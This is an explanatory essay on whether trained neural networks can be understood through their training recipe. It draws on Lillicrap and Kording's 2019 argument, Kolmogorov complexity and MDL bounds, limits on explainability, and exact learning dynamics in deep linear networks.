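# Can a trained neural network be compressed only through its objective, learning rule and architecture?

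## The argument and its premises

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers called weights (or parameters). The program passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear operation to the sum and sends the outcome to the next layer. Connecting every unit in a layer of 1,000 to every unit in another layer of 1,000 takes a million weights, and large language models have many billions. The weights start out random, and a training procedure, rather than an engineer, adjusts them a little at a time until the network does its task well.

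Anyone who has the file can read every weight of a trained network, but will learn almost nothing from it about how the network recognises a face or finishes a sentence. Researchers disagree about what to do next. Those who work in mechanistic interpretability search the trained network for parts whose job a person can state. Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind and Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that the weights of a capable network have no compact description, and that the short set of instructions that produced them is much easier to understand. They were more interested in the brain, and conjectured that the rules by which brains develop and learn may be far easier to understand than the tuning and connections that result. They urged neuroscientists to study those rules.

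### What people choose and what training sets

The people who build a network choose its architecture, which is how the units are arranged and connected and which operations they perform. They also choose an objective, often called the cost function or the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. For a network that labels photographs, this could be the error in its labels. Last, they choose a learning rule, the procedure that changes the weights to improve the objective.

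Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, describe the simplest learning rule under the name "twiddle". Nudge one weight slightly and measure the cost again. If the cost fell, move the weight in that direction; if it rose, move it the other way or leave it alone. Then go on to the next weight. This works, but a network with a million weights needs a million measurements for a single round. Backpropagation gets the same information far faster. It computes how sensitive the cost is to the weights of the last layer, uses that to compute the sensitivities one layer back, and continues to the first layer. Gradient descent then changes every weight at once:

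new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight w, and η is a small step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times on different batches of examples.

The objective, learning rule and architecture together form the recipe. The recipe alone does not determine the weights. To reproduce them exactly, an engineer also needs the training data, the order of the examples, the starting weights, the random seed and all the settings. Together with the recipe, these make up the full training specification.

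The weights are also distinct from the function, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the network computes. Many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. A short description of a network could therefore describe either its particular weights or its function, and the second description may be much shorter. Shortness is usually measured by description length, the number of bits needed to state something in an agreed language.

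### From a hundred lines of code to millions of weights

Lillicrap and Kording begin by observing that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about the look of many kinds of object. At 40 characters a line, 100 lines of code come to about 32,000 bits, while a million weights at 32 bits each come to 32 million. But the program also reads in a large collection of photographs, and a full count has to include those bits too.

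A long list can have a short equivalent. For example, a few lines of code can print as many digits of π as anyone wants. So we can conclude little from the difference in length without some reason to think that the weights have no shorter form.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the point with two games. Three rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, such as "complete your own line if you can" and "block your opponent's line if you must". A network that plays tic-tac-toe might have thousands of weights, but a person could still understand what it does from the rules. They expect no such list for Go. Go players do have rules of thumb about which groups of stones live and which die, and some of these apply in nearly every game. A great many other patterns each come up rarely but together decide a large share of games, which statisticians call a heavy tail. Cutting the list off at any point makes the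 play worse, and nobody knows how long the full list would be.

They argue that object recognition resembles Go. As evidence, they note that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 free parameters. That is far fewer than the millions of weights in the original networks, but at 500 numbers to a page it would still fill a 200-page book. The figure is fairly weak evidence for a true minimum, because it reflects only the methods engineers had tried by 2019. It shows that a description of roughly this length exists, but not whether a much shorter one does.

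Because of where a trained network's information comes from, Lillicrap and Kording find it plausible that the network can be compressed only so far. The objective, learning rule and architecture contain nothing about dogs or violins. The network learns about them from photographs of a world that, Lillicrap and Kording argue, does not compress. No formula generates the look of a dog, and knowing what a dog looks like helps little with a violin. If most of a network's information comes from such a world, its weights need about as much room as the facts they record. It then makes sense to study how the network learns, because that can be described briefly.

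Weights can be complicated for reasons other than the complexity of the world, which weakens the step from a complicated world to complicated weights. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on the resulting sequences. The model predicted future positions very accurately. But when the researchers fine-tuned it to infer the gravitational forces, it gave different force laws for different subsets of the data. The orbits follow from a single line of physics, yet the network had learned a patchwork of heuristics. "It predicts Newtonian orbits" would still describe most of its *function*, but anyone who concluded that it does so by using Newton's laws would be wrong.

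### The test of building a network by hand

Lillicrap and Kording propose a test for any language meant to explain how a network recognises objects at a level between the raw weights and the training recipe. The language is useful if someone could use it to write a strong network directly, without training. The rules of tic-tac-toe pass this test because a patient programmer can turn them into weights by hand. In 2019 nobody had anything close for ImageNet, so by this test the descriptions of edge detectors, texture detectors and object parts common in papers on vision networks did not yet amount to understanding.

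This standard is severe, and much of geology and medicine would fail it. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) proposed a milder standard, taken from the physicist Richard Feynman, that people understand a theory if they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Engineers, for example, know a good deal about how fluids flow without running a full simulation for every pipe. Similarly, someone who could predict which photographs will mislead a network, and why, would understand something about it even if they could never write down its weights. Much of the disagreement about whether interpretability has succeeded arises because some people have the first standard in mind and others the second.

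Gao and Ganguli hoped for a hierarchy of coarse-grained models, each leaving out details that do not matter for a given behaviour. The usual precedent is the physics of gases, where pressure, volume and temperature are enough to describe a litre of air for most purposes, even though it contains an astronomical number of molecules. Lillicrap and Kording reject the analogy. Averages work for a gas because its molecules are interchangeable, so swapping the velocities of two of them does not change the pressure. A trained network stores its knowledge in the differences between its weights, which averaging removes.

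Two points in Gao and Ganguli's own paper favour this rejection. Researchers can observe everything about an artificial network, including each connection, the activity of each unit, the learning rule and every example it has been given, but Gao and Ganguli admit that this had not yet led to understanding. The general results they could list concerned how a network's functional complexity grows with its depth, how weights come to mirror the statistics of the inputs, and how saddle points (flat places in the error surface that are not its bottom) affect learning. These results are all about architecture and training, and none explains how a particular network does its job.

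When neuroscientists record hundreds of neurons during a controlled task, a much smaller number of dimensions usually captures most of the variation. Gao and Ganguli argue that this is in large part because the task is simple, and they derive an upper limit on the number of dimensions from the task itself. If an animal only ever reaches in a few directions, and neural activity varies smoothly with the reach, then only so many patterns can appear, however many neurons the experimenters record. They confirmed this in recordings from monkeys that reached in eight directions. If their explanation is right, the finding gives little reason to expect an equally short description of a brain, or a network, that is processing something as varied as natural scenes.

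### The genome and the brain

The same argument applies to the brain. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each. An adult brain has on the order of a hundred trillion synapses, too many to list individually in that space. What evolution passes on about the brain must therefore be rules for growing and adjusting it, and these must be much shorter than a full description of the resulting wiring. The remaining information must come from experience.

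Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, starts from the same arithmetic but reaches a different conclusion. He agrees that the wiring diagram must be compressed to fit in the genome, a constraint he calls the "genomic bottleneck". But he argues that most animal behaviour is innate and results from highly structured connections present at birth. If he is right, many working circuits depend little on incompressible lifetime experience, and those circuits can be described in no more space than the genome takes up. The genome argument also doesn't address whether a person could read such a description, since 750 megabytes is very little compared with a brain but still far longer than a textbook.

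Lillicrap and Kording do not claim to prove any of this. They qualify their pessimism about trained networks with "for the moment" and allow that understanding may still be possible.

### A framework for neuroscience

A few months later the same two researchers joined a much larger group to turn the idea into a research programme. *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) proposed that neuroscientists describe the brain through its objectives, learning rules and architectures, as engineers do with artificial networks. Marblestone and colleagues, including Kording, had suggested in 2016 that the brain optimises cost functions within a structure already suited to its problems. They also suggested that the cost functions differ between brain areas and change as the animal grows up. A brain with dozens of objectives that change during development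 would take far more than a hundred lines of code to describe in this way.

According to Richards and colleagues, the framework explains how the responses of neurons emerge but does not yield a compact prediction of what those responses will be. They expect any model that does predict them to be far from compact. They compare the situation to natural selection. That theory can be stated in a paragraph and explains how species come to have their traits, but a biologist cannot derive the anatomy of a giraffe from that paragraph.

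They also decline to count the data as a fourth component. Two networks with the same architecture, objective and learning rule will learn very different things if one is trained on photographs of animals and the other on X-rays. Since the three components are identical, the difference must come from something else. Omitting the data may do little harm to a general account of how responses emerge, but it could leave out most of what matters in explaining why a particular network gave a particular answer. The comparison with evolution supports including the data, since a biologist explaining the shape of a finch's beak mentions the seeds on its island as well as evolutionary theory.

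Andrew Saxe, a member of the group, co-wrote one of the sharper criticisms within a few months. In *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) complain that the framework as it stood gave neuroscience "only the scantiest roadmap". They ask what hypothesis about mechanism an experimenter can test if computations simply emerge from blind optimisation. Under the framework, hypotheses become design choices. Saxe and colleagues grant that some choices bring networks closer to biology. Recurrent connections, for example, improve the fit to neural recordings, especially for difficult images. But they find no principle in the framework for making such choices.

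They also cite figures that make it hard to infer a brain's recipe from how well a network matches that brain. The best image classifiers explained about 60% of the variance in the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a region of the primate brain that responds to objects. Networks that were substantially worse at classification explained only 5% less. In a comparison based on brain imaging, trained networks beat networks with random weights by only 5 to 10% in most visual regions. If training changes the match so little, the match is weak evidence of which objective or learning rule the brain uses.

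Some evidence has since emerged against the expectation that predictive models must be large. In 2026 a team at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton published compact models of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. According to ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain’s Visual Neurons Actually Work*, the team began with a network of 60 million parameters that predicted how the neurons respond to images. They trained smaller networks to imitate it, then removed redundant filters step by step. The final models had about 10,000 parameters per neuron, roughly 5,000 times fewer, and Carnegie Mellon University describes their predictions as still highly accurate. Most of the large model was therefore unnecessary for predicting a single neuron. But each small model covers only one neuron, and a region of cortex contains millions, so the result does not show that a whole region has a compact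 model. A person would also need to do some work to explain what the 10,000 parameters do.

### Three claims that the argument runs together

The 2019 papers contain at least three theses, though they are often cited for only one, that trained networks can be understood only through their objective, learning rule and architecture. A result that refutes one of these theses may not refute the others.

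The strongest claim is (a), that no short description of the weights exists. It concerns the length of the description, regardless of whether a human could understand it. Lillicrap and Kording support it with the ImageNet figure and the argument about an incompressible world. Richards and colleagues come near it only where they expect predictive models of neurons to be large. The Go example counts against it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program Lillicrap worked on, learned Go in 2017 from the rules and from playing against itself, without any human games. Its code, the rules of Go, the random seed and the settings together form a short description that could in principle regenerate its weights. What the program learned came from a great deal of computation, not from a complicated world.

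The Go example gives much better support to (b), the claim that no description exists that people can read and use. Someone could have the short program that regenerates AlphaGo Zero and still have no idea why it chooses one move over another. The heavy-tailed list and the test of building a network without training also concern (b). On the most natural reading, so does the hedge "for the moment", because what people can read depends on their tools and concepts. Lillicrap and Kording do not go as far as a view that Saxe and colleagues report from the literature of the time, that neural systems are fundamentally uninterpretable and theories of their structure are "just so stories".

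Neither claim entails the other. Weights could be compressible but unreadable, as with Go. They could also be incompressible as a list of numbers even though a person could describe what they do in a page, as with a tic-tac-toe network whose weights contain a lot of random residue from training. Interpretability researchers mostly aim for the second possibility. They look for features (properties of the input that a network represents) and circuits (connected sets of features that perform an identifiable computation), and they don't need an exact account of every weight.

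The remaining claim, (c), is that the recipe is the best explanation available. Both papers support it, and Richards and colleagues rest their case almost entirely on it. Because the claim is comparative, it depends on the alternative explanations and on the question being asked. The objective, architecture and natural images seem to explain why so many vision networks develop edge detectors in their first layer, and a list of one network's weights would add little. But the recipe explains almost nothing about why a particular network labeled a husky as a wolf, because the recipe is the same for a network that labels the husky correctly.

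Some researchers who study training now see the two kinds of account as complementary. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls a theory of how networks learn "learning mechanics" and argues that it could help mechanistic interpretability. Such a theory could make the field's core assumptions precise, including the assumption that complex computations are composed of simpler, modular ones. It could also explain how and why mechanisms form during training, which interpretability researchers have so far studied less than the mechanisms themselves.

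## What information theory says about the claim

Lillicrap and Kording's strongest claim is that the weights of a capable network have no short description. Information theory measures the length of a description in bits and exactly defines the shortest possible description of a file, so parts of the claim can be checked by calculation.

### The shortest program that prints the weights

Any file is a string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list of results can print them.

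The definition needs a fixed programming language, but changing the language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, because a translator between two languages is a program of fixed length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also reviews the conditional version, K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input.

A training run can serve as a program of this kind. Put the training code, the data and the random seed into one file, add an instruction to print the final weights w, and the file is a description of w. The shortest description cannot be longer than this one, so

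K(w) ≤ |code| + |data| + |seed| + c

The bars stand for length in bits, the code includes all the settings, and c is a small constant for the instructions that join the pieces. If the person who wants the weights already has the data, the program can leave the data out:

K(w | data) ≤ |code| + |seed| + c

Both bounds require a training run that repeats exactly. Runs on graphics processors often don't, because the processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. Engineers can keep the order the same, but this slows training somewhat.

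AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, is a good worked example. It has about 60 million weights. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it on about 1.2 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories.

| Part | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | 100 lines of 40 characters | about 4 KB |
| Random seed | one integer | 8 bytes |
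| Labels | 1.2 million × 10 bits | 1.5 MB |
| Weights | 60 million × 32 bits | 240 MB |
| Photographs | ImageNet training files | over 100 GB |

The hundred lines rely on a software library. A self-contained program would be perhaps tens of kilobytes longer, but still far shorter than the weights.

With the data included, the bound is more than 400 times the size of the weights. That makes it useless, because a program that contains the weights and prints them needs only 240 MB. Smaller photographs don't change this. AlexNet's were scaled down to 256 by 256 pixels, and even at 10 KB each they would take up 12 GB. Without the data, the bound falls to a few kilobytes, but the code and seed don't determine the weights, because the same program prints a different network for each collection of photographs.

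So the recipe is much shorter than the weights only if the training data are supplied separately. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge this, tracing most of a network's information to the world. The conditional bound implies that all but a few kilobytes of the shortest description of AlexNet's weights is information that the training data also contain. But it doesn't determine whether that information amounts to 200 MB or 200 KB.

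The seed counts for only 8 bytes because a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output looks random, expands it into 60 million starting weights. If AlexNet's starting weights had come from a physical source of noise, a full training specification would have to list them, which could take as many bits as the trained weights. The length of an exact description therefore depends partly on where the randomness came from, even though that makes no difference to what the network can do.

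The bound is also almost the same whatever the network has learned. Replacing the ImageNet labels with pseudorandom ones takes one more line of code and a second seed, and a large enough network can memorise them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites Zhang et al. (2017) for the point that networks trained on randomised data may memorise it without ever learning to generalise. Only the network trained on the real labels can recognise a dog in a new photograph, yet the two networks' bounds differ by a few dozen bytes. The bound is lowest for an untrained network, because a few kilobytes of code and a seed are enough to print all 60 million of its random weights.

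### Why nobody can prove that the weights are incompressible

These are all upper bounds. Proving that no short description exists would require a lower bound, which is very hard to establish.

Most strings can't be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short programs, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by 10 bits or more. A 240 MB file picked at random is almost certainly incompressible. But this argument doesn't apply directly to the weights of a trained network, because they are the output of a training run and not a random pick.

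There is also no general method for computing a file's K. Running every shorter program to see whether one prints the file doesn't always work, because some of these programs run forever and no general procedure can tell which.

In 1974 the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that proofs have a similar limit. A program could work through all the proofs in a formal system until it found one showing that a specific string has a complexity above a million bits, and then print that string. The search routine might take 3,000 bits, and writing down the number one million takes another 20. A program of about 3,020 bits would then have printed a string that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so a sound system contains no such proof. AlexNet's weights take up 1.9 billion bits, but according to Finzi and colleagues, a typical formal system often can't prove that any specific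 string has a complexity above a few thousand.

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that if trained networks are impossible to understand, researchers might start looking for a way to prove it. The most direct proof would show that the weights of a given network are incompressible, but Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof even if the claim is true. If the claim is false, anyone can refute it by producing a short program that prints the weights.

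It is still possible to prove a lower bound that holds with high probability. Suppose someone labels the 1.2 million photographs at random, and a network memorises every label. The photographs and the weights together determine the labels. Random labels almost certainly have no description much shorter than 1.5 MB, so neither do the weights, even for someone who already has the photographs. But this network has learned nothing about dogs or violins, and the argument fails for real labels because a photograph of a dog already contains most of the information needed to work out the label "dog".

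### Short programs that take a long time to run

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and Finzi and colleagues think this makes it a poor measure of what a network has learned. Their example is AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. It too learned from a short program without human games, so its weights have low complexity. The program became better than any human player, yet by this measure training added almost nothing, which they regard as plainly wrong.

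Their alternative counts only programs that finish within a time limit. Among these they choose the probabilistic model P that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second is the average number needed to write down the data X with the model's help. The principle of minimum description length (MDL) is to choose the model with the smallest total, here with a time limit added. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the chosen model *epiplexity* and the remaining term *time-bounded entropy*. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because "every outcome is equally likely" is a very short model, but they have high time-bounded entropy. The output of a good pseudorandom generator also has high time-bounded entropy, even though it is all produced from a short seed, because no observer with a realistic amount of time can predict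 it much better than by guessing. Finzi and colleagues prove that this entropy is close to the maximum for generators that meet the standard cryptographic definition.

When time is limited, a network's weights are much more useful than its full training specification, because in practice the only way to get an answer from the specification is to train the network. By the usual estimate, training a network with N weights on D tokens (fragments of words) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, while running it takes about 2N per token. For a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, recovering the weights from the specification takes about 10²⁰ operations, while processing a token with the trained network takes about 2 billion. With unlimited time, it would hardly matter which of the two a person had.

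A training run can also help estimate how much information the weights hold. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first token in a code based on the network's current predictions. Both then train on that token, so their networks stay identical, and they use the updated network to code the next one. At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained weights. Subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the data with the final network from the total sent gives an estimate of the information in the weights. This equals the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss averages half a bit per token above its final value over a billion tokens, the estimate is 500 million bits, or about 63 MB, however many weights the network has. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction rests on a heuristic argument. They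 also use a more rigorous code, in which one network learns from the outputs of another, but it is harder to evaluate.

They report that the structure a network can extract from a typical dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than the random detail in it. This weakens Lillicrap and Kording's inference that the weights are incompressible because the world is. Most of ImageNet's hundred gigabytes could be random detail, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. AlexNet cannot have stored much of that detail, because its weights take up less than a quarter of one percent as much space as the dataset.

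### Weights, functions and explanations

Anyone compressing a network first has to decide what to preserve. Preserving the exact weights is the strictest choice, but most users only need the function the network computes, usually within some tolerated error.

AlexNet has two hidden layers of 4,096 units near its output. Reordering the units in one of these layers, along with their connections, leaves every output the same, so 4,096! different lists of weights (4,096 × 4,095 × … × 1) compute the same function. A list that records one particular order uses log₂(4,096!), or about 43,000 bits, on a choice that never affects an output. An engineer can save those bits by sorting the units, for example by their first incoming weight, because the receiver then knows the order in advance. But 43,000 bits is only about 5 KB, so this doesn't make the network much smaller.

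Some of the freedom in choosing weights is continuous. A hidden unit in AlexNet adds a constant, its bias, to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias, and halving all of its outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function.

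Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove a theorem about how much this freedom can shorten the description of a function. A sender and a receiver agree on an architecture. The sender has n examples from some source and transmits a model, followed by the examples encoded with that model. The redundancy Rₙ is the number of extra bits compared with a code based on the true probabilities of the source. There is a code for which

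Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where O(1) is a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

The learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the definition of "good" gets stricter. If a good setting is one whose predictions are within a small error ε of the truth, the volume shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ. Halving the tolerated error therefore adds about λ bits to the description of where a good setting lies. With n examples, there is no benefit in specifying the model more finely than an error of about 1/n, because the examples can't reveal finer differences. Setting ε to 1/n gives the leading term, λ log n. The multiplicity, m, is a whole number that determines a smaller correction.

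If all d weights matter independently, λ is d/2, so a model with two weights has a λ of 1. If one of the two has no effect on the function, λ falls to 1/2. Urdshals and colleagues give an example with a more complicated shape in which λ is 1/4. The freedom to reorder hidden units multiplies the volume by a fixed number, so the 43,000 bits it accounts for are part of the O(1) remainder and don't change λ.

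Suppose that AlexNet's 60 million weights all mattered independently and that there were 1.2 million examples. The leading term would be 30 million × 20 bits, or about 75 MB, compared with the 240 MB that the weights occupy. If λ were a tenth as large, the term would be 7.5 MB. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody knows the true λ of a network like AlexNet. The theorem also describes what happens as n becomes very large, and 1.2 million examples is hardly large for 60 million weights. It assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the source exactly, which is unrealistic for photographs or text. It establishes that a code of this length exists, but not whether a shorter one does.

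Even so, λ is more informative than the Kolmogorov bound because it depends on the solution that training found. Urdshals and colleagues point out that a network can reach a given loss by memorising its data, which uses a large fraction of its weights, or by finding a general solution that uses few. The general solution should still work after much coarser rounding. They estimate that each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits if the loss is allowed to rise by ε. In the Pythia family of language models, their estimates of λ closely matched how far they could round the weights.

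In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) also use MDL, but they apply it to explanations, treating the network's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the model. The total description length is the length of the explanation plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the behaviour from it. They propose looking for the shortest explanation whose errors stay below a chosen tolerance. Some other researchers instead judge an explanation by how short a proof about the network it allows.

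Gauderis and colleagues accept that the length of an explanation depends on the reader. In Kolmogorov complexity, changing the language only adds a constant to the length of a description, but for a human reader that constant can amount to years of study. "It computes a Fourier transform" is a short explanation for an engineer, but someone without the mathematics would need to read a textbook chapter first.

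The shortest account of a function may also describe a method that the network doesn't use. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two programs that find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, one by repeated subtraction and the other by taking remainders. They give the same answers through different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that an explanation give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its intermediate steps to match the network's own. An explanation that meets the second requirement may have to be longer, because it must reproduce those steps as well as the outputs.

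### How long an exact explanation must be

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) uses these ideas to derive a limit on interpretability. It proves that an explanation with no errors must have a complexity of at least K(f), where f is the function the network computes. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an explanation with no errors is itself a description of f. A perfect explanation can still be shorter than the weights. For example, a network that plays tic-tac-toe by the usual rules has a short perfect explanation, at least for legal positions.

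Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the task. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, to any precision, the probability that the network gives to each output. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the network gives to the correct output y for an input x. Let E be the length of the explanation in bits, and C(y | x) the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Then

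−log Q(y | x) + E + 2 log(E + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the network, the input or the output. The proof works by building a program. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the network's probabilities and use them to encode the correct output in about −log Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and this code together are enough to produce y from x, so they can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so. A good network gives correct outputs a high probability, which makes the first term small. If the correct outputs are complex, the explanation must then be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that for most applications people will have to give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts that matter.

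For image classification, though, the inequality is a weak constraint. A label from a list of 1,000 can be written in 10 bits, so C(y | x) is at most about 10 bits plus a constant, and even a very short explanation satisfies the bound. Treating a batch of photographs as a single input raises this limit by at most 10 bits per photograph.

A long passage of text could have a much higher C(y | x). But a text can be continued in many reasonable ways, so even an excellent network gives a low probability to the actual continuation, and the first term is large too. Suzuki and Wang show that the two quantities need not be close in general. How far apart they are for real text is unknown, because there is little hope of computing the average of C(y | x). To support the assumption that real tasks are complex enough, Suzuki and Wang point out that text generation did not work well until large language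 models arrived. This suggests that the tasks are complex but doesn't measure how complex they are.

They also leave partly faithful explanations and limits on computing time for later work. Most interpretability researchers look for partly faithful explanations, so the theorem has little direct bearing on whether they will succeed.

### Compression and understanding

The argument for studying the recipe also depends on a link between short descriptions and understanding. Lillicrap and Kording write that compactness has so far been necessary for anything they would call meaningful understanding, although they allow that people or other intelligent beings might find ways to reason about things that have no compact description. They don't claim that compactness is sufficient, and they say that people could not understand even the most compressed ImageNet networks of the time.

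A zip file is a short description that explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this example to argue that explanations are compressions "of a particular kind", namely those that help someone understand. This qualifies the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's view of understanding as compression. The definition is of limited use, because we still need to know which compressions help.

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) use prediction to distinguish understanding from compression. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand, but only Kepler's laws can be used to predict where Venus will be next month, because they exploit regularities in the planets' motion rather than in the notation. Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding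 something means having a mental model of how its parts are related that makes prediction possible. Such a model also makes compression possible, because what can be predicted doesn't need to be stored. They therefore reject Chaitin's slogan "comprehension is compression" if it means that the two are identical.

Even a compression that captures the right structure can be awkward to use. Logicians normally work with several connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not". In 1917 Jean Nicod showed that a single one-line axiom was enough, written with only the connective ↑, which means "not both". But "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and longer statements quickly become unreadable. Queloz and Beckmann consider this reduction counterproductive for everyday reasoning, but a real advance for anyone who wants to understand logic itself.

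Similarly, the training recipe is short but takes an enormous amount of computation to apply. Lillicrap and Kording value it mainly because it helps engineers build variants and apply them to new problems. It does help, because it captures regularities in how training produces networks. But explaining how one finished network reaches its answers requires describing regularities in that network's own computation.

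Queloz and Beckmann also give a reason to doubt that understanding always has to be compact. They use the term "opaque understanding" for models that predict very well but are too complex for anyone to state, and they include many deep learning systems. People prefer a few clear principles partly because human memory is limited and partly because they need to demonstrate their understanding to others and teach it. Training a network only to predict accurately doesn't create these pressures. If this is right, compactness matters most for understanding that people need to share, and how compact an explanation has to be depends on its use. An engineer looking for one fault in a network might be able to use an explanation that is much too long to teach.

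## What theories of training predict about trained networks

A recipe explains a trained network well if someone can use it to predict what the network will be like. In their primer *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, Yang and Wang (2020) acknowledge that the link from the learning problem, architecture and training algorithm to the trained network is typically not rigorous. They make an exception for simplified cases in which theorists have solved the whole training process mathematically, citing work by Andrew Saxe, who also co-wrote the 2020 criticism of the deep learning framework for neuroscience. These cases are the best support for the recipe view.

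### An exact solution for linear networks

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyzes networks without the nonlinear operation that units normally apply. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so a stack of layers can't compute anything that a single matrix couldn't. Depth still changes how the network learns, because the output depends on products of weights from different layers.

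Their main example is a network with one hidden layer that learns to predict an item's properties. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits the table of correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs, such as "animal rather than plant", with a pattern across the outputs, such as "moves rather than has roots". The mode's singular value, s, measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the data.

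Saxe and his co-authors assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the weights start out small and lined up with the modes. Each mode then develops independently of the others. Let p be the strength of a mode's connection into the hidden layer and q the strength of its connection out. Gradient descent on the squared error changes them as follows:

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)  and  τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

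The network's overall strength for the mode is a = pq. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

If t counts passes through the data, τ is one divided by the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. Starting from a₀, a mode reaches half its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

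Starting from a₀ = 0.01, a mode with s = 4 is half learned at about 0.75τ and a mode with s = 1 at about 2.3τ. At a learning rate of 0.001, these times are about 750 and 2,300 passes through the data, respectively. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached only about 4% of its final strength. A network without a hidden layer would learn half of each mode at nearly the same time, around 0.7τ.

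Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used this equation to model how children learn broad categories before narrow ones. In a slightly enlarged version of one of their examples, a network learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move and the two plants have roots. Each item also has a property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. With a₀ = 0.01 again, the network learns the distinctions in this order:

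| What the mode captures | s | Half strength at |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.05τ |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 1.49τ |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 2.30τ |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 2.30τ |

The equation also predicts a temporary mistake. The network's answer to whether a salmon can fly, where 0 means no and 1 means yes, is a sum of contributions from the modes. The mode for what all four items share and the mode for animals both raise the answer, because the canary flies. The mode that separates the canary from the salmon lowers it, but develops later. The answer therefore climbs to about 0.3 at 1.8τ before it returns to 0. Saxe and colleagues derive the same rise and fall in their version, and compare it to children who temporarily believe that worms have bones. They also prove that a network without a hidden layer never makes this kind of mistake.

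When training ends, the network computes the closest approximation to the correlation table that a hidden layer of its size can represent. Anyone can calculate this approximation directly from the data without training a network. The theory therefore saves a great deal of computation, and it gives the order and timing of learning as well as the final singular values.

It doesn't necessarily give a shorter description of the function, though. One network that Saxe and colleagues simulated in 2013 had 32 inputs, 32 hidden units and 1,000 outputs, or about 33,000 weights. Its correlation table has 32,000 entries, nearly as many. For a dataset with millions of examples, the table would be much shorter than the data, but someone would still have to supply it, because the recipe determines only the form of the equation and every s comes from the data.

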